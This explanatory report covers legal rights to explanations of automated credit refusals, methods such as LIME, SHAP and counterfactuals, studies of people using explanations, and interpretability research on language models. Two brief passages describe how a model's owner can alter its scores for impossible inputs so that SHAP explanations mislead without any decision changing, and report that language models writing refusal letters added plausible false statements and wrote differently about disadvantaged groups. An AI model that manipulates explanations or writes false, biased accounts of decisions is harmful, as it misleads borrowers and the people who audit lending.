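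A company that wants to protect information must therefore give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides whether the person may see all of it or only part. The same procedure covers other people's personal data, such as the comparison scores on the Vienna expert's list. Staff of the supervisory authorities are bound by professional secrecy, so a company can't reasonably object that showing them a formula amounts to publishing it.

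Under this arrangement, someone can check an explanation even if the person who received it cannot. The Vienna court could examine the formula and the comparison scores, determine whether the company's account was true, and release to CK only what she needed. This improves on the OECD's text, which does not specify who decides whether a claim of secrecy is justified.

The process is also slow. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after CK had won a final decision, and it left the court in Vienna to weigh the company's trade secrets against CK's right to an explanation. Few people would litigate for that long over €10 a month, and a company that overstates its trade secrets loses little if the customer gives up.

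### The AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, sorts systems by risk and excludes those used exclusively for military purposes. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan as a high-risk use. According to the overview, one reason for the law is that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision.

Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and changed the timetable. Its preamble gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. The Omnibus postponed some of the provisions on explanation but not others, so the three that matter most to a borrower have to be considered separately.

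Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 13*, the provider (maker) of a high-risk system must design it so that deployers (the organisations that use it) can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". "Interpret" here means making sense of a result, much as in NIST's usage, rather than following the computation. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, tested accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people.

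The vendor of a scoring system would thus owe documentation to the bank, but nothing directly to the borrower. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A vendor whose system has no such feature may have little to write about it, but must still make the output clear enough for the bank to use properly. The vendor can supply test results and statements of purpose without anyone understanding the computation. The article will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027.

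Since 2 August 2026, **Article 50** of the AI Act has required providers of systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the system must be designed for a genuine two-way exchange and must communicate with the person directly rather than through a human intermediary. Systems that work only in the background are not covered. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

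A bank's loan chatbot would normally be covered, but the scoring model behind it would not, nor would a model that a clerk runs on the applicant's form. The OECD's clause on notice is unclear in this situation, as discussed in the previous section, but the Commission's reading is that the borrower is not owed notice here. Article 26 does require organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or assist a decision about them. That article is in the postponed part of the Act, so this notice, too, is due for credit scoring only from December 2027. Organisations can comply with either article without understanding a model's computation.

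Article 86 comes closest to giving most refused borrowers what they want. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person affected by a decision can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most kinds of high-risk system. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

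The right in Article 86 applies even if a loan officer is involved, because the decision need not be solely automated. The explanation must cover the "main elements of the decision", which should include the bank's cut-off as well as the model's output. But "main elements" is looser than the GDPR's "procedure and principles actually applied", and a deployer could describe the system's role without describing how it works. Article 86 therefore requires a deployer to disclose the AI's role and give reasons for the decision, and a bank could probably do both without understanding the model.

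The right in Article 86 formally exists already, although its start date is hard to establish. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), from Austria's social affairs ministry (the Sozialministerium), gives its start date as 2 August 2026. The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 86, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended timetable, still lists 2 August 2026 as the general application date.

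But the European Parliament and Council also rewrote the transitional rule for older systems. If a provider put a high-risk system on the market before the high-risk rules begin, the Act applies to its operators only if the design changes significantly after that date. For credit scoring, those rules begin on 2 December 2027, and every scoring system now in use is already on the market. Read literally, the transitional rule suspends Article 86 for all of them. The preamble also allows a vendor to keep supplying units of the same model after December 2027 as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but private lenders have no such deadline.

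A court might read the exemption more narrowly, since it seems to have been written mainly to spare companies from redesigning and recertifying products, and explaining a decision requires neither. Until one does, a borrower would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone. The article also applies only to the extent that no other EU law already gives the same right.

### The Consumer Credit Directive

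Another EU law, the Consumer Credit Directive, creates a duty of explanation for consumer loans. Its Article 18 has applied since 20 November 2026. Member states have to write the directive into national law, so a borrower relies on the national version.

The right arises whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data", according to the text reproduced by Lawplayer, a legal website. This is a much lower threshold than the GDPR's. A clerk who runs the form through a model has used automated processing, even if the clerk makes the decision. The consumer can request a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing. Guillem Izquierdo, in *Consumer rights in the creditworthiness assessment by automated data processing*, counts this as one of three safeguards, along with the rights to express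 a point of view and to have the lender review the assessment and its outcome.

The directive presents all three as forms of human intervention. A borrower should therefore be able to reach someone at the bank who can discuss the case and review it, much like the designated staff member in UNESCO's recommendation. The directive also requires the lender's assessment to rest on relevant and accurate financial information, according to a summary by the European Parliament, and bars lenders from treating social networks as an external source.

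The directive requires lenders to give reasons and some general information on the logic and risks. Its wording doesn't cover the computation inside the model, and a lender could probably comply with the kind of statement that the Court of Justice suggested for CK. No court has yet had time to decide how much "logic" a consumer should receive. The GDPR judgment is an obvious guide, since both laws use the word and aim to let people contest the result.

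The protection covers only consumers. A self-employed farmer who borrows for the farm is not acting as a consumer, and would have to rely on the GDPR if the refusal was fully automated or on Article 86 of the AI Act if it was not.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The American duty is older and narrower. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or tell them that they can ask for reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires those reasons to be the principal ones. Citing internal policy or saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The vague refusal letter in the previous section would probably fail this test, and the one that named the debt ratio and the late payments would pass.

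Under the official commentary on the regulation, a lender that uses a scoring system must give reasons that the system actually scored, and may not omit a principal factor because the applicant would find it strange. If an applicant scored poorly mainly because of their address, the letter has to mention the address. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Debt ratio" is an acceptable reason, even if the letter doesn't give a ratio that would have been low enough. An American borrower can therefore expect a precise list of factors, but not the account of the logic that the GDPR requires.

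Lenders may choose among methods for picking the principal reasons, and the choice can change the answer. One method permitted under the commentary compares the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed. Suppose that in the two-input model those people averaged a debt ratio of 0.5 and 0.8 late payments. The refused applicant's debt ratio took 1.8 off the score, against 1.5 for the comparison group, a shortfall of 0.3. The late payments took off 1.0, against 0.4 for the group, a shortfall of 0.6. This method therefore ranks the late payments first, although the debt ratio took more off the applicant's score, and both orderings describe the model correctly.

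In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, told lenders that they must give specific and accurate reasons even when their algorithms are complex. The agency can withdraw that guidance, but the requirement to give specific reasons is in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself, and only Congress can repeal it. The requirement applies only to credit and does not create a general right to have automated decisions explained.

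### Complying without understanding the model

| Rule | Who owes it to whom | Applies from | Which of the four requests it meets | Could a lender comply without understanding the computation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The controller, to the person concerned | May 2018 | Notice, some documentation, reasons | Probably, if it can establish how the person's data affected the result |
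| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider, to the deployer | 2 December 2027 for credit scoring | Documentation | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | The provider, to people who interact with the system | 2 August 2026 | Notice | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer, to the affected person | 2 August 2026, but existing systems may be exempt | Notice of the AI's role, reasons | Probably |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | The lender, to the consumer | 20 November 2026 | Reasons, some documentation | Probably |
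| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The lender, to the applicant | 1970s | Reasons | Only if it can identify the factors that actually counted |

None of these laws entitles a borrower to the fourth thing, an account of what the model computed at each step. The Vienna expert's list came closest, but the Court of Justice treated a formula as insufficient on its own and potentially secret. A bank may therefore use a large neural network for lending even if it cannot say what the network's intermediate results represent.

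A bank has difficulty ensuring that the reasons it gives are true. EU law requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", and the American rules require the factors actually scored. The bank can test a single counterfactual directly by changing the figures and running the model again. But it has to divide responsibility among dozens of inputs that may affect one another if it wants to rank the reasons for a refusal. It can do this for a logistic regression with simple arithmetic once it has chosen a comparison group. It needs a separate explanation method for a neural network, and any error in that method can make the reasons in the borrower's letter wrong.

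## How explanations of single decisions are produced and tested

When a bank scores applicants with a model that nobody can follow, it usually gets the reasons for a refusal from a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model is finished. The method typically changes an applicant's details, runs the model again and records how the score changes. This requires only the model's inputs and outputs, so the same software can work on a neural network, a large collection of decision trees or a vendor's secret model.

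Practitioners mostly use three kinds of explanation. A local surrogate is a simple model that approximates the complicated one for applicants similar to the one in question. Shapley values divide the score among the inputs. A counterfactual describes a change that would have reversed the decision, and is the kind of statement the Court of Justice suggested for CK. Surrogates and Shapley values are both feature attributions, which assign each input part of the responsibility for the output.

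### A credit model with four possible scores

The differences are easiest to see in an invented model that is small enough to check by hand:

Score = 60 − 20L − 10M − 20LM

L is 1 if the applicant has a late payment on record and 0 if not. M is 1 if the applicant moved house recently and 0 if not. The last term subtracts another 20 points if both are true. The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 50.

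| Late payment | Recent move | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60 | Approve |
| No | Yes | 50 | Approve |
| Yes | No | 40 | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | 10 | Refuse |

The applicant who wants an explanation has both a late payment and a recent move, and scores 10. Nobody with this table would need an explanation method. But the table for a model with thirty yes-or-no inputs would have more than a billion rows, so a method has to try a small selection of them and summarise the results.

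### Local surrogates

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is the best-known method for building a local surrogate. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published it in 2016. The software makes many altered copies of the applicant's data and scores each one with the bank's model. It then gives more weight to the copies that more closely resemble the original, fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the weighted scores, and reports that model's coefficients as the explanation.

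The example has only four possible copies. If the software weights them equally, the best linear fit is 65 − 30L − 20M. This surrogate misses every true score by 5 points, which is enough to change a decision. It gives an applicant with a recent move and no late payment a score of 45, a refusal, whereas the bank's model scores that applicant at 50 and approves the loan.

Suppose the software ignores the copy that differs from the applicant in both respects. The fit becomes 80 − 40L − 30M, which reproduces the other three scores exactly but gives an applicant with neither problem a score of 80 instead of 60. Both surrogates are valid LIME explanations. They differ because someone had to decide how similar a copy must be to the applicant to count as "local", and the bank's model doesn't determine that choice. With more inputs, the software also has to draw its copies at random, so two runs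 on the same applicant can produce different explanations.

### Shapley shares

SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reports that SHAP has become the dominant method for data in rows and columns.

The calculation starts from a comparison, here an applicant with neither problem, who scores 60, and adds the refused applicant's features one at a time. If the late payment is added first, the score falls to 40, and the move then takes it to 10. If the move is added first, the score falls to 50, and the late payment then takes it to 10. The late payment therefore lowers the score by 20 points in one order and 40 in the other, an average of 30. The move lowers it by 30 or 10, an average of 20. The shares are −30 and −20, which add up to the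 whole change from 60 to 10.

For any number of features, the share of feature j for applicant x is:

Φⱼ(x) = Σ [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}, x) − v(J, x) ]

Here d is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set J of features that leaves out j. v(J, x) is the model's average output when the features in J have the applicant's values and the rest take values from a comparison group. The second bracket is therefore the change in that average when feature j is added to J. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly those in J come before j, where |J| is the number of features in J. With two features, this fraction is always one half.

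With 20 features, the sum for a single feature has more than half a million terms. Fast exact methods exist for decision trees, but for most other models the software has to approximate the sum.

The formula has another problem when features are related. Its most widely used version fills in missing values regardless of whether the resulting person could exist, so the calculation may include the model's score for a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The training data contained no such person, so the score may be close to arbitrary, but it still affects the shares. Someone who controls the model can exploit this by changing its scores only for impossible people, which alters the explanations without changing any real decision.

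The choice of comparison matters even in the four-row model:

| Comparison | Its score | Share of the late payment | Share of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant with neither | 60 | −30 | −20 |
| An applicant who moved but has no late payment | 50 | −40 | 0 |
| An applicant with a late payment who did not move | 40 | 0 | −30 |
| All four kinds of applicant in equal numbers | 40 on average | −17.5 | −12.5 |

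Each row is a correct calculation for the same applicant and the same model. The move accounts for none of the explanation when the applicant is compared with other people who have moved, but all of it when the comparison is with other people who have late payments. US lenders must also choose a comparison group for their principal reasons. A borrower who isn't told which group was used can't interpret the shares properly.

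The borrower also can't tell from the shares what to change. Suppose a second bank uses the simpler formula 60 − 30L − 20M. It too scores this applicant at 10, and its shares are the same, −30 and −20, when the comparison is an applicant with neither problem. The two banks could therefore send identical explanations, even though clearing the late payment would raise the score to 50 at the first bank, enough for approval, and only to 40 at the second, which would still refuse.

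### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change to the applicant's details that would reverse the decision, which software finds by searching. In the first bank's model, removing the late payment alone gives 50 and an approval, while removing the move alone gives 40 and a refusal. The explanation is therefore that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had no late payment. Anyone with access to the model can confirm this by running it once more, which is a large advantage over both kinds of attribution.

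To find the smallest change, somebody has to decide whether one late payment is a bigger change than €2,000 of income, and which details the search may alter. No borrower can undo a late payment, although it may eventually drop off the record. Changing one detail can also change another. A borrower who takes a better-paid job to raise their income also resets their time with the employer, and the model may count that against them. A counterfactual that assumes everything else stays the same would then describe the model correctly but be useless as advice.

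A borrower may also have many ways to reach approval. DiCE, a popular program, looks for a varied set of them so that the borrower can choose. But its search begins at random, so its suggestions can differ between runs.

A related method, called anchors, looks for a rule that is enough to determine the decision. In the example, "everyone with a late payment is refused" is a perfect anchor because it holds whether or not the person has moved recently. The applicant can see from this rule that waiting until the move is less recent will not help.

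### Testing whether an explanation matches the model

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computed. Testers commonly compare a surrogate's predictions with the model's, or reset the supposedly important inputs to see whether the output changes. They also explain decisions about nearly identical applicants to see whether the explanations are stable, or build a model with a known rule to see whether the method recovers it. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, sorted the tests from 362 publications into 41 groups. With so many tests available, a passing result means little unless testers report which test they used and why it suits the case.

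Resetting inputs is probably the most intuitive of these tests, but like SHAP, it depends on the choice of comparison. Suppose a tester resets the applicant's features to those of someone with neither problem. Resetting the late payment raises the score by 40 points and resetting the move raises it by 30, which matches the order of the SHAP shares in the table's top row. If the comparison is instead someone with a late payment who hasn't moved, resetting the late payment changes nothing and resetting the move still changes the score by 30. That matches the SHAP shares in which only the move counted. Because the test and the explanation use the same comparison, the test can't show that the comparison was sensible.

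Some critics think post-hoc explanations can never be fully faithful. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue, much as Rudin did, that a surrogate which matched the original completely would be an understandable version of it, making the black box unnecessary. They would rather have experts verify a system's outputs than explain them afterwards. The argument is persuasive about surrogates, which are meant to stand in for the model, but less so about a counterfactual, which makes one limited statement. "Without the late payment you would have scored 50" is entirely true of the first bank's model, even though it leaves most of the model undescribed.

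### Testing whether an explanation is informative

A letter that only repeated the applicant's score would be perfectly faithful to the model but worthless as an explanation. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines whether an explanation gives its recipient any information about the model beyond the score.

Their definition assumes that the recipient knows roughly what type of function the model is, for instance a decision tree. Learning the score rules out every tree that would have scored this applicant differently. The explanation then rules out every remaining tree that would have come with a different explanation. The explanation is informative if, for some number of further applicants drawn at random, it has some chance of ruling out a combination of scores for them that was still possible before the explanation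 was given. Otherwise it is uninformative.

The answer turned out to depend mainly on how complicated the model is allowed to be.

| Type of explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (how quickly the score changes with each input) | Any differentiable function | The gradient is limited in size and cannot change abruptly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
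| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Perfect anchor | – | Even for trees of any depth |
| Some counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | A tree of any depth or any continuous function | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| The nearest counterfactual | – | Even for trees of any depth and all continuous functions |

LIME is a variant of the idea behind gradient explanations, and Günther and colleagues note that many of their negative results also apply to explanations that can be derived from a gradient.

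The SHAP result holds because SHAP uses only the model's average score and its scores for people, real or imaginary, who share at least one exact value with the applicant. If the inputs are finely measured, such as income to the cent, a person drawn at random will almost never share one. A deep enough tree can have a separate tiny branch for each person drawn. Someone could then change all those people's scores and adjust other scores to keep the average the same, without changing the applicant's SHAP explanation. This remains possible when explanations are collected for any finite number of applicants.

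The nearest counterfactual gives a guarantee about a whole region. If the closest approved version of the applicant is a certain distance away, the model must refuse every version that is closer. Real programs search by rules of thumb, however, so they usually can't guarantee that they have found the nearest one. A perfect anchor also describes a whole region, since every applicant who satisfies its rule gets the same decision.

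These results concern what explanations can establish with certainty, and they are more pessimistic than everyday experience because a trained credit model rarely behaves as erratically as the trees in the proofs. Günther and colleagues accept that such explanations are useful for finding bugs and exploring data, where an occasional wrong hint does little damage. They leave open whether many explanations together could make some models improbable without ruling them out. Their proofs cover only tabular data, so they don't settle how well explanations of text or images would work.

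The results are a more serious problem for the refused borrower, who cannot tell whether the bank's model is well behaved. The bank can find out, because it can run the model as often as it likes. Its letter could include a range within which the advice holds, for example that the bank would approve anyone with the applicant's income and no late payments as long as their debt ratio stayed below 0.5. The bank would have to check that range, which is more work than running SHAP once. It could instead use a shallow decision tree and say so, which would make the explanation informative and perhaps hardly necessary.

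### Matching methods to legal rules

Several research teams have studied which of these methods would satisfy the laws a lender must follow, and they mostly report that the methods and the rules do not fit well. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) attributes the mismatch to a difference in purpose. Computer scientists tend to treat transparency as a property of an algorithm and an end in itself, while European law treats it as a means to other things, such as holding someone accountable. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) separates areas of law that concern a single decision from those that concern the model as a whole, and derives different requirements for each. A 2026 systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber also examines the gap between law and explanation methods.

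*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to rank explanation methods. It scores ten widely used methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, including whether an explanation names only factors that mattered, whether it names all of them, whether it stays the same when the input barely changes, and whether it is short. A legal expert on the team then worked out which properties each article of the Act demands and how firmly. The final score is a weighted average between 0 and 1.

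For Article 86, the affected person's right to an explanation, SHAP scored highest at 0.80, followed by Anchors at 0.68 and RuleSHAP, which turns SHAP results into rules, at 0.67. Applying the same formula to the published marks for DiCE, a counterfactual method, also gives 0.67. LIME scored only 0.40, mainly because its explanations are unstable and easy to manipulate. SHAP also scored highest for the articles on instructions, human oversight and technical documentation.

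The scores below first place are too close for their order to mean much, and the marks depend on judgement. Sovrano and colleagues had ChatGPT propose the marks, then changed every one after consulting the literature. The ranking held when they made modest changes to the legal weights, but they did not test changes to the marks. SHAP received full marks for naming all the factors that mattered and no others. In the four-row model, SHAP gives the late payment a share of −40 or zero depending on the comparison, so full marks seem generous unless the bank can justify its comparison. The ranking also leaves out whether a borrower could use the explanation to challenge a decision, which is the main reason for having the right to an explanation. Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove compliance, and the ranking is more useful as a shortlist.

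In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), researchers showed legal scholars explanations produced by current methods and asked how well they would serve under the GDPR. The scholars found the explanations hard to understand, missing some information they wanted, and poorly suited to helping people exercise their rights, though their overall views ranged from sceptical to optimistic. The scholars also did not fully know what the methods can do, which suggests that a lawyer and an engineer would each struggle to choose a method alone.

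### When a language model writes the letter

A list of SHAP shares means little to most borrowers, so some developers now have a large language model turn it into a letter. The language model is describing another system's decision, not its own reasoning. In one of the letters that Van den Bulck and colleagues generated, the applicant learns that the main factor against them was the 48-month repayment period they requested, when approved applicants averaged around 18 months. Lay readers in earlier studies preferred such written accounts and found them easier to understand.

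The extra step can also add errors. Van den Bulck and colleagues trained models on four public datasets covering credit, employment and education, and picked 100 people from each who had received an unfavourable prediction. Five language models then wrote explanations from the SHAP results. Each produced one version when given the person's protected characteristic, such as sex, age or race, one without it, and one when given a false value. The underlying predictions never used the characteristic, so any effect it had on the explanations must have come from the language model.

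All five language models treated groups differently on at least some measures. Some letters contained plausible but false statements, prompted by details that were more common in some groups than in others. When given the protected characteristic, the models also explained less to some groups that have historically faced discrimination, or wrote about them more negatively. Using a more accurate language model removed the differences in truthfulness, and withholding the characteristic removed most of the other differences. A bank would need to do both, and to check the letters as well as the credit model and the SHAP shares behind them. None of the five was among the strongest language models available by late 2026, so newer systems may well make fewer false statements.

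### Tests with people

Even a faithful and well-written explanation might not help anyone. Experiments usually test this by giving participants a series of cases, showing them an AI system's prediction with or without an explanation, and measuring what they decide. Researchers may also measure how well participants understand the system, how much they trust it and how often they follow its predictions. One of these outcomes can improve while another gets worse. For example, a person who follows every prediction appears to trust the system and works quickly, but also follows every wrong prediction.

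Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles in which people sorted cases into categories. The results are given as g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread between individuals. People with AI predictions and explanations did clearly better than people with no help (g = 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76, about 4,600 participants).

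Most of that benefit seems to come from the predictions. When Haag compared people given predictions and explanations with people given only predictions, the difference shrank to 0.09 (interval 0.01 to 0.16) across about 7,700 participants. If the typical spread in accuracy were ten percentage points, this would be slightly less than one extra correct decision in a hundred.

Even this small gain may be an overestimate. The gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but only 0.05 in those with a low risk, which was not distinguishable from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Feature attributions had a small positive effect of 0.11. The effects of example-based explanations (0.07) and counterfactuals (−0.02) were not distinguishable from zero, but the differences between the three types could be due to chance.

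Some explanations can help and others harm even when the average effect is near zero. Haag describes an experiment with medical images in which people who saw why the system had reached a result reported less mental effort and performed better than those who got more elaborate explanations. In an investment task, explanations changed which information people paid attention to, and some made worse decisions as a result. Haag suggests that an explanation helps when its form suits the task. This is plausible, but few of the studies tested it.

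A newer and much larger analysis offers more favourable evidence. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, and the gain was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). Generative systems can give long explanations in ordinary language, which might work better than the bar charts in many older studies.

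This result is weaker evidence on explanations than Haag's, though, because it compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better AI systems or easier tasks. Haag's smaller figure comes from people who had AI predictions with and without explanations, so it is much closer to isolating the explanation's effect. Vaccaro and colleagues call their finding exploratory and recommend controlled experiments. They also found that people with AI did worse, by 0.35, than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

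Explanations may work better when people can learn from them. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reanalysis of 370 experimental conditions from 74 studies, found promising signs where participants received explanations and also learned how each case turned out. A plausible reason is that people who never learn the outcomes can't tell which explanations accompanied mistakes. This feedback is hard to provide in lending, where a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid and never learns whether a refused applicant would have.

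### Trust and reliance

Explanations do more for trust than for accuracy. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust across 90 studies. More trust is good only if the system deserves it. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), an overview, reports that rule-based and example-based explanations often led people to rely more on a system's predictions, even when the predictions were wrong. It also reports that explaining individual predictions did not significantly improve performance over showing how confident the system was, which takes far less effort.

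In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants made a decision on their own, saw the AI's advice and then decided again. To separate good reliance from bad, the researchers counted how often people who had been wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who had been right kept their answer despite incorrect advice. Some participants had a dashboard of explanations, while others could ask questions in a conversation. Those with the conversation understood the system better and trusted it more, but both groups relied on the AI too much. A more fluent conversational version run by a large language model made this worse. The researchers suspected that explanations had given people an exaggerated sense of how well they understood the system.

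CG3HCI's *New UMUAI Paper* (2025), an announcement by a human-computer interaction group at the University of Cagliari, describes another experiment, in which 288 participants worked with an AI assistant that recommended approving or refusing loan applications. The team varied the style of explanation and the confidence that the assistant displayed, and measured accuracy, reliance and mental effort. They also compared participants who enjoy thinking hard with those who don't, since the first group might get more from an explanation. The two groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy or effort. Both paid most attention to the details of the loan, then to the explanation, and least to the information about the AI.

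Participants in these experiments mostly played the loan officer. A refused borrower instead needs to work out whether the decision was mistaken and what they could change. An explanation that barely improves an officer's accuracy might still show the borrower that the bank recorded a late payment that never happened. Accuracy scores would not measure that benefit, or the harm done by a convincing letter that gives the wrong reason and persuades someone with a good case not to appeal.

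## What interpretability research studies

Interpretability research examines the computation between a model's inputs and outputs, whereas LIME, SHAP and the other explanation methods in the previous section need only the inputs and outputs themselves. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers look for the parts of a trained neural network that produce a behaviour, then change those parts to check that they have found the right ones.

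Much of this research concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots. A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It adds that token to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

### Activations and features

As text passes through the network, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Anyone who has the model can record them, but working out what they represent is much harder. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of recent research by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares this difficulty to that of interpreting activity in the human brain.

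Studying one neuron, and so one number in the list, at a time often fails because a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept across many of them. A concept then corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of values across the neurons. Researchers call such a direction a feature, whereas in credit scoring a feature is an input.

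A network with only two neurons could represent three concepts, with French as (1, 0), chemistry as (−0.5, 0.87) and poetry as (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron is used for all three, so its value alone is ambiguous. The test for a concept is to multiply each neuron's value by the corresponding number in the concept's pattern and add the results. A chemistry text produces (−0.5, 0.87), which scores 1 for chemistry and −0.5 for each of the others. A poem about chemistry produces the sum of the two patterns, (−1, 0), which scores only 0.5 each for chemistry and poetry. Representing more concepts than neurons in this way therefore works best when few concepts are present at once.

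The idea that concepts correspond to directions is a hypothesis. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) notes that it has wide support but that some researchers contest it.

### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody knows in advance which directions a real network uses. To find candidates, researchers train a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. In Jørgensen and Hansen's notation it has two steps:

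z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

Here x is the activation and z lists the strength of every feature in the dictionary, so z is much longer than x. The function σ sets any strength below a threshold to zero. The second step multiplies the direction of each remaining feature by its strength and adds the results to produce x̂, a reconstruction of x. The W and b terms are parameters, and each row of W_dec is the direction of one feature.

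Training adjusts the parameters to make this quantity as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the number of features in use multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose. Suppose one autoencoder has an error of 4 and uses 20 features, and another has an error of 1 but uses 100. If λ is 0.01, their totals are 4.2 and 2, so the more accurate one scores better. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 6 and 11, so the sparser one does. The model doesn't determine λ, just as it doesn't determine the comparison group in SHAP.

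The formula does not require a feature to be meaningful to people. To label a feature, researchers or another language model read the passages in which it is most active and describe what those passages have in common. They have no correct answers to check the labels against, because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses. The dictionary may also be missing some of those concepts.

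### Circuits and attribution graphs

Researchers look for circuits because a list of active features doesn't show how the model gets from a question to an answer. A circuit is a group of features and the connections through which they produce an output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic draws circuits as attribution graphs.

The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation, but a transcoder uses the activation to predict the output of the model's blocks of neurons, so its features can replace the neurons. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, had 30 million features.

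The team then builds a replacement model for one particular prompt. They keep the original model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between positions in the text, and add error terms to make up for whatever the transcoder got wrong. With these fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

A = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the strength of s and wₛₜ is the weight of the connection between them. A feature with a strength of 2 and a connection of 0.3 contributes 0.6. The graph shows features as points and contributions as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software removes the least influential parts, and researchers group features with similar roles by hand.

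The replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but the error terms guarantee this match, so it is no evidence that the two models work in the same way. The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and the researchers have to test it by intervening on that model.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce Austin. There was also a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they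 replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. This swap should have made no difference if the Texas features had not helped cause the original answer.

### How a model added 36 and 59

The same methods show how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59. Ameisen and colleagues recorded which features were active across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which gave them an unusually complete description of what each feature responds to. They then traced the graph for 36 + 59.

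The model worked along parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. Another dealt only with the last digit. It detected that one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and a feature that works like an entry in an addition table led to a feature for sums ending in 5. A third path had intermediate precision. Together the paths gave 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

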